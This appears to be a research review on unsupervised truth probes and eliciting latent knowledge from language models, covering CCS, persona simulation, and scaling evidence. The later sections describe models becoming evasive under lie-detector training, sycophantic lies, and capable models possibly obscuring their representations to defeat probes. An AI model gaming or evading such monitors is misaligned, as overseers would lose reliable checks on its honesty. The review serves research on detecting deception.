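Farquhar and colleagues reject Burns's first hypothesis because a good text predictor benefits from representing the beliefs of many agents. In internet text, these agents include political groups, cultures, followers of various superstitions and famous people. Stricter consistency checks would still not exclude the beliefs of a coherent agent. Farquhar and colleagues meant their experiments with Alice's opinion to illustrate this, but matching words could explain the clearest results.

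In their companion post, they add that the agents could also be non-human. A misaligned superintelligent system would probably have a good model of an aligned one. It might also simulate an agent identical to itself except for being wrong about the question we ask, since imagining the consequences of being wrong is a useful way to reason. Burns's test on questions beyond human knowledge could not distinguish the model's own belief from the beliefs of these agents, because a simulated superhuman agent would be confident too.

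Doubling the number of candidate agents adds only one bit to the information needed to single one out. It is harder to find a question on which two agents disagree and a reason, other than a label, to prefer one answer.

Space in the activations may limit how many truth-like features a model represents. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, consider it implausible that a pretrained model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows in most contexts. This supports Burns's claim about what a model *consistently* represents. But a prompt can bring out a feature that is usually absent, and a probe trained on that prompt may then find it.

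A more basic objection is that a base model, one trained only to predict text, has no beliefs of its own. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises the view behind this objection, which is that language models infer what kind of agent produced a text and simulate that agent. An extension of this view treats a chatbot as one assistant character, which further training has selected and refined from the many characters learned in pretraining. If this is right, "the model's own belief" might refer to the assistant character's belief when the model is a chatbot, and to nothing when it is a base model.

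Farquhar and colleagues avoid the philosophical question by focusing on whatever in the model leads to consistently successful predictions. Burns doubts that current models have beliefs in any deep sense, and doesn't think his approach needs them to. For a probe, the practical question is whether a model represents the correct answer even while imitating someone who gets it wrong.

### Models that err when Bob is present

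Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error if it mentioned Bob. For example, in addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

They considered three possibilities. The model might represent each character's answer only when that character is present. It might represent both answers all the time. Or it might always represent either the truth or what some typical character believes, and adjust its output to suit the context.

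In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is an average AUC of 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts.

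| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | Not tested |
| PCA probe | 54% | 36% |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |

All three methods recovered a good part of the correct answers while the model was giving wrong ones. A supervised probe trained with correct labels in Bob's own contexts did almost as well as the ceiling, so nearly all the information about truth was present. But Bob's answers also seemed to persist when Alice was present, since probes trained to predict them in Bob's contexts did not simply switch to the model's correct output. This fits the second possibility best.

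Supervised probes from the middle layers usually kept tracking truth when Bob appeared, while those from later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. The relative size of the truth and output features could explain this. In Alice's contexts, the model's output is the correct answer, so a probe may learn both features. When Bob is wrong, the larger feature determines the probe's classification, as in the earlier example of a probe trained only on "Banana" texts. The output feature is more likely to be larger in late layers, where the model is preparing its output.

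CCS and the PCA probe rarely switched to following the model's output in any layer. When they found the right answers in Alice's contexts, they generally found them in Bob's too. Mallen and colleagues see this tendency as the main attraction of both methods and suggest building it into supervised ones. Part of the tendency may arise because they took the contrast-pair activations at the answer word, and fine-tuning did not train the models on texts that continue past that word.

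Both methods did worse when trained on all the questions, although they need no labels and should benefit from more data. Salience may be one reason. Suppose truth and output have separate directions, each with a variance of 1. In Alice's contexts they always agree, so together they form one component with a variance of 2. If half the data comes from Bob, whose answers are right half the time, the correlation across all the data falls to 0.5, and the largest component they form has a variance of 1.5. A distractor with a variance of 1.8 would then be the largest component in the mixed data, but not in Alice's alone.

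Varying the wording caused a larger drop. On Mistral-7B, replacing a single template with varied prompts reduced the share recovered from 67% to about zero for CCS and from 59% to 6% for the PCA probe. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every varied prompt with the same question about factual correctness raised the share to 52% for CCS and 64% for PCA. Logistic regression could still recover the correct answers from the varied prompts, but they were apparently no longer the most prominent feature.

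Mallen and colleagues warn that each character's answers may not persist across contexts the same way in ordinary language models. Fine-tuning probably overwrote some of what the models learned in pretraining, and the characters' answers did not have to share capacity with large amounts of other knowledge. The models had also learned the correct answers to many of the questions in pretraining, long before they learned Bob's errors. Features learned earlier tend to account for more variance, so truth probably had an advantage over Bob's answers that it might lack against a character familiar from pretraining.

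### Historical characters and long conversations

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested more familiar characters, including Darwin, on Llama 3.3 70B. They compared false statements that a character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scored the statements with a supervised truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

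Fine-tuning made the model identify as the character 98% of the time, but raised the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged on these beliefs, the model defended them 14% of the time. More thorough training in the character's values and outlook raised the scores by 0.12. Training that makes a model broadly malicious produced the largest change, 0.28, measured on statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities. For ordinary role-play, then, the probe continued to track something other than the character's beliefs. But it still scored the character's false beliefs higher than false statements the character would have rejected, so what it tracked was not fully separate from those beliefs.

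A conversation can have a stronger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a supervised direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the direction could not just track the expected reply. They then replayed conversations in which a model claims to be conscious or describes the spiritual power of chakras. Answers to basic science questions stayed in place along the direction, but factual and non-factual answers to questions about the conversation's topic switched sides. CCS usually scored below chance on the questions about the topic.

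When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped depending on the role the model was playing. Stories presented as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think this pattern fits role-play better than a change of belief. If they are right, even a direction that robustly identifies factual answers in short prompts can track a character's answers later in a conversation. Ranking directions by their variance in the original prompts would not predict this.

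### General and domain-specific truth directions

Different subjects may also have their own truth directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have some truth directions that work in all domains, some that work in only one, and others at every level in between. They tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics.

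Supervised probes trained on one type generally worked on the others. They failed on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise; their AUC there was about 0.55. They did no better when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made true statements count as lies. A probe for literal truth would have ranked those statements in reverse and scored near 0, and a probe for what the prompt called for would have scored near 1, so the actual result suggests a mixture. Yet a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so there was a general direction that probes trained on narrower sets had missed.

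To find both general and domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues first trained probes on all domains and removed each direction they found before searching for the next. They then removed directions shared by only some domains and searched each domain separately. The first general direction had accuracies between 85% and 100%. The directions found last were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. Unlike Roger's 20 probes, these directions produce different classifications, so they cannot all be copies of one feature.

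Their measure of similarity also helps with Burns's question about functional equivalence. For probes with directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ and test data with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. It is 0.8 for two single-coordinate probes in the earlier example, although their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. Across pairs of domains, it explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Computing it for Roger's probes on questions that people cannot answer would show whether the probes are functionally equivalent there, again without labels.

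A direction can be general without being the one the model relies on. In a smaller Llama model, shifting activations along most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while shifting them along the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

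For an unsupervised probe, the mix of training data helps determine which direction has the most variance. In data from one domain, the general truth direction and that domain's own direction both separate true from false, so the top component can combine them. If we pool $k$ domains of equal size, each domain-specific direction varies in only one of them, which divides its variance by $k$, while the general direction keeps its full variance. With five domains, the general direction has the most variance unless a specific one separates the texts more than $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times as strongly. Pooling doesn't give the general direction this advantage over a direction that tracks the beliefs of a simulated agent with opinions on every subject, because that direction also varies in every domain.

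## What would have to hold in stronger models

Researchers could score almost every probe discussed so far because they knew the right answers. Unsupervised probes are meant for claims that nobody can check, so a tie-breaker that favors truth on checkable questions is useful only if it also favors truth on those claims. Burns gave reasons to expect this in stronger models, while Christiano doubted that it would last once a model's beliefs are no longer based on human text.

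### From checkable questions to the rest

Friedl and colleagues proved that perfect feedback on checkable questions does not guarantee honest answers to other questions. In one of their examples, an AI system is trained on an engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. Suppose the engineer is right about all the training code but would miss subtle faults elsewhere. A system that judges the code and one that predicts the engineer's verdicts then earn the same reward throughout training. If the training procedure does not favor either, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. If the engineer instead makes mistakes on the training code that the system can learn to anticipate, every system that performs as well as possible will predict the engineer.

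Like the theorems about tied probes, the result for perfect feedback shows that a bad solution exists, not that training will find it. The result assumes indifference, which a preference for what is simple or salient inside the model would violate. It is therefore compatible with the hope behind truth probes but doesn't support it.

Because CCS works from the same kind of input on easy and hard questions, Burns counted success on human-level questions as evidence about harder ones. But he cautioned that current models may represent only what a person would call true, and that stronger ones may add a separate feature for what is actually true. A probe that works today could be finding the feature for what a person would call true. He wrote that the CCS experiments did not show how future models will represent claims when nobody knows whether they are true.

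### Whether knowledge connects to sentences

Burns imagined a model that learns to predict news articles from their dates. If it did this well for future dates, it would encode a great deal of information that people don't have, but it might still never compute whether a given sentence is true. Burns compared this to MuZero, a game-playing system whose superhuman concepts have no connection to language.

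Burns expected that a suitable prompt could lead a model to represent whether a statement is true. A model can predict a text better if it guesses what kind of author wrote it. If the prompt leaves a real chance that the author is truthful and knows more than any person, working out which statements such an author would consider true helps the model predict the text. Burns also thought it would be much easier to make a model represent whether a statement is true than to make it report this in its output, and a probe needs only the representation.

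This worried Christiano most. Models that learn from human text have to deal with statements as people use them, which may be why truth is easy to read from their activations. If a model learns mainly in other ways, its concepts need not stay close to human sentences. Christiano therefore wanted to know whether unsupervised probes would work on systems that play Go, which do not start from a large body of true sentences. Burns agreed that this was worth testing.

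Research on chess comes closest to such a test. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from the network of a system that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers searched without labels for concepts in the same system that were absent from human games. They looked for sparse linear directions, checked that another AI system could learn each concept, and had four leading grandmasters study puzzles that illustrated the concepts.

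Knowledge beyond the human level can therefore have a simple form even in a system that never learned from people. But the search covered only sparse linear directions, so it does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge has a more complicated form. The concepts had no names, so the researchers needed puzzles to convey them. A probe that compares "Yes" with "No" would not work on AlphaZero, because it needs a sentence for the answer to apply to and AlphaZero does not use sentences.

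### How truth directions change with scale

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark compared Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They pooled statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" and plotted the first two principal components. In the smallest model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the middle model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for the two forms. In the largest model, true and false statements separated in the same direction for both forms.

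Marks and Tegmark explain such patterns by salience. Suppose a model represents truth with projections of $a$ and $-a$, and whether the first number is larger with projections of $b$ and $-b$. The second feature agrees with truth in every "larger" statement and disagrees with it in every "smaller" statement. In a balanced mixture, the two features are uncorrelated and have variances of $a^2$ and $b^2$. If $b$ is greater than $a$, the first principal component tracks the order of the numbers, so true "larger" statements and true "smaller" statements fall on opposite sides. If $a$ is greater, the component tracks truth. On this reading, truth became more salient than number order between 13 and 70 billion parameters.

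The largest model also responded more to directions that CCS had found. Marks and Tegmark trained CCS on the number comparisons, then shifted activations along its direction while the model judged Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model is as confident that false statements are true as it normally is about true ones, or the reverse. Making false translations pass as true scored 0.08 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.57 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Making true ones pass as false scored 0.17 and 1.02. But a direction fitted only to likely and unlikely text scored 0.68 and 0.27 on the same two tests in the largest model, so a strong effect on the answers does not prove that a direction represents truth.

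Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained supervised probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. They counted a topic as a success if the AUC exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
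| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only some models have a consistent truth direction and that more capable models are more likely to have one. Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger but older Llama-2-13B, which suggests that capability matters more than size. However, an AUC just above 0.5 is a weak criterion, and they used only one layer in each model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction that reverses under negation is still about as strong as the general one. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for the Instruct version, so some of the failures they found might disappear in later layers.

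People can easily judge all of these statements. In an online discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise*, Marks pointed out that truth probes often work on negated statements, where the true version tends to be the less probable text. He agreed that this separates truth from likely text but not from what people think. Scale may also strengthen the features that compete with truth. A more capable model probably represents other agents' beliefs better too, so truth could become easier to read from the model without ranking higher among those features.

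Claims beyond human knowledge will often take several steps to work out, and truth directions do worse when a task requires intermediate results. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* tested this with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on these statements. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained the answer in a form that the first probe missed. In arithmetic, a probe trained on expressions with two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on expressions with three.

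The four models in that study had at most 9 billion parameters and could not write out any reasoning before the probe read their activations. A stronger model might do more of its reasoning internally. If it reasons in writing first, its conclusion will be in the text, and a probe might then detect only that written conclusion.

Vicidomini also found that the gap between a single truth direction and a full linear probe widened as the share of facts that a model could not produce grew. A stronger model knows more of any fixed set of facts, so a single direction should work better on that set. But people would most want to use a probe on questions near the edge of what the model knows, where the gap may widen again.

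There is no evidence yet from the strongest current models. The largest models that Ying et al. (2026) and Canavan et al. (2026) used were openly available ones with 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current systems.

### Guessing an author's gender

The gender-prediction task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* is one of the few tests in which a model does much better than people. Each question gives two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asks which author is more likely to be the man. The researchers used coherence maximisation to find labels, with only one rule, that reversing the order of the posts must reverse the answer. Accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for training on correct labels and about 60% for people.

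The labels cannot just be copies of human guesses. If one set of answers to yes-no questions is 80% accurate and another is 60% accurate, the two differ on at least 20% of the questions. The human accuracy figure comes from only 100 test questions, so it could be off by about 10 points, but the gap is larger. An unsupervised method can therefore reveal an ability that human labels would have hidden.

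The test is weaker evidence about claims beyond human knowledge. The bloggers had stated their gender, so people knew the right answers even though the annotators couldn't guess them. A model can also learn this ability from human text, because many blog posts reveal who wrote them and noticing the signs helps it predict the text. The model did not have to express a discovery of its own in human language, which is the step that worries Christiano. Coherence maximisation is also not a probe, so its success does not show that a simple direction in the activations represents the answer.

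The same work also tested a stronger model, the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers used its labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. People have written a great deal about what makes an answer helpful or harmful, so this too is a success on concepts that human text contains.

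In a further experiment with Llama models, the labels from coherence maximisation worked better than labels with the same number of errors placed at random. The researchers suspect that their labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, which would explain why the method works so well. But the labels would also fit if that understanding were wrong.

### Who can change the ranking

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody tries to interfere with what a model represents. Whoever writes the prompts or supplies the data can change which feature is most salient without access to the model's weights, because salience depends on the texts as well as on the model. They can do this without removing the information about truth.

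A small change in variance may be enough to make a PCA probe find the wrong feature. Suppose truth has a variance of 1 in the contrast-pair differences and an unrelated feature has a variance of 0.95. With enough data, the probe finds truth. If the unrelated feature's variance rises to 1.05, the probe finds that feature instead, and its accuracy drops to 50%. Truth is still as easy to read as before, so a supervised probe's accuracy would not change.

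Training can also change what a probe reads. If developers reward a model for answers that a probe classifies as true, the model can get the reward by giving more true answers or by changing its activations so that false answers pass. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can produce either result. The detector in that study mostly responded to whether an answer was true, but it also relied partly on spurious correlations. Discarding models that score badly on a probe also selects for good scores, even if developers never train on the probe's output.

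Further training can make a truth probe less accurate even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Ying and colleagues compared pretrained models with their chat versions. Supervised probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The representation of sycophantic lies had moved away from that of other false statements.

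A capable model might also try to obscure its representations. Burns assumed for his argument that it does not, and Canavan and colleagues exclude AI systems that deliberately resist elicitation. Their results describe how probes fail without such resistance, so they are likely to be optimistic about models that do resist.

### Four conditions on the feature a probe finds

Stronger models would first have to represent truth simply even where people do not know the answer. The evidence for this is indirect. Truth directions become more consistent in more capable models, and AlphaZero represents some superhuman concepts linearly. To test it directly, researchers could save a model's activations on statements that nobody can settle yet, then train a supervised linear probe once a proof or measurement has settled them. If the model could work out the answers but the probe did no better than chance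 on held-out statements, truth would not have a linear form there, and no tie-breaker could help a linear probe find it.

Truth must also rank first in the data people actually apply the probe to. It did not rank first in the political statements of Canavan and colleagues. To test a new dataset, researchers could add a few similar questions with known answers and train the unsupervised probe without those answers. The condition fails if a supervised probe can sort these questions correctly but the unsupervised probe cannot. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because people can answer the added questions, and truth may rank lower on questions they can't answer.

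The ranking must also stay the same when the prompt is reworded. In the experiments with different prompts on Mistral-7B, it often changed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that asking a model whether a simple factual statement is correct can make the supervised truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Different directions can still give the same verdicts, so researchers should compare verdicts rather than directions.

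This comparison requires no labels. Let two probes, trained on different wordings of the same yes-no questions, have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and disagree on a fraction $D$ of the questions. As with Roger's orthogonal probes, the disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the error rates:

$$D \le e_1 + e_2.$$

If two probes disagree on 20% of the questions, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. This holds even after researchers choose the signs that make the probes agree most. Agreement doesn't show that either probe is accurate, since both may have learned the same feature other than truth.

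Finally, the ranking must be one that nobody with an interest in the result can change. Farquhar and colleagues changed it with a few words of text, which refutes the condition for the probes and prompts they used. To test a new system, one team could finalize its probe and checks in advance, and a second team could then try to make the probe fail using only what a real opponent could control. One success would refute the condition. If the second team fails, a more skilled opponent might still succeed, and the result would be weak evidence about a model that has been trained further since the test.

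### Noticing a failure without labels

The fifth condition is that people would notice if any of the others failed. Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods may fail silently. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody can measure its accuracy on such cases, so its faults might stay hidden until it fails catastrophically.

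The usual signs of a good probe don't help much in telling whether it has found truth or a rival feature. A probe for a rival feature can have a low loss on new questions and give confident answers. Probes trained from different random seeds can also agree, as they did on Chinchilla when they predicted Alice's stated opinion. Disagreement between seeds is a useful warning, but it won't appear if the rival feature is prominent enough.

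Checking a sample of easy questions is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose common opinion is right about 99% of the questions people can check. A truth probe with 5% random errors is 95% accurate on them. A probe for common opinion with the same rate of random errors is 94.1% accurate, since

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.941.$$

Researchers would need about 2,300 questions for this difference to equal two standard errors, and they would have to know in advance that an honest probe should score 95%. On harder questions where common opinion is right only 60% of the time, the second probe would score 59%.

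The check needs far fewer questions if they are ones that most people get wrong. A truth probe would still get about 95% of these right, while a probe for common opinion would get about 5% right, so a handful would distinguish them. However, this rules out only common opinion, because a probe for what experts believe would also pass, as would one for the beliefs of a simulated agent who knows everything the experts know.

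Researchers could test the fifth condition with a blind trial. One group, who know the labels, would prepare many datasets so that an unsupervised probe finds truth in some and a rival in others. A second group would receive the texts, activations and probes without the labels and try to identify the datasets where the probe found a rival. If the second group did no better than guessing, the condition would fail for the checks they used. A good result would apply only to the kinds of rival that the first group included, and they could include only rivals that people can recognise.
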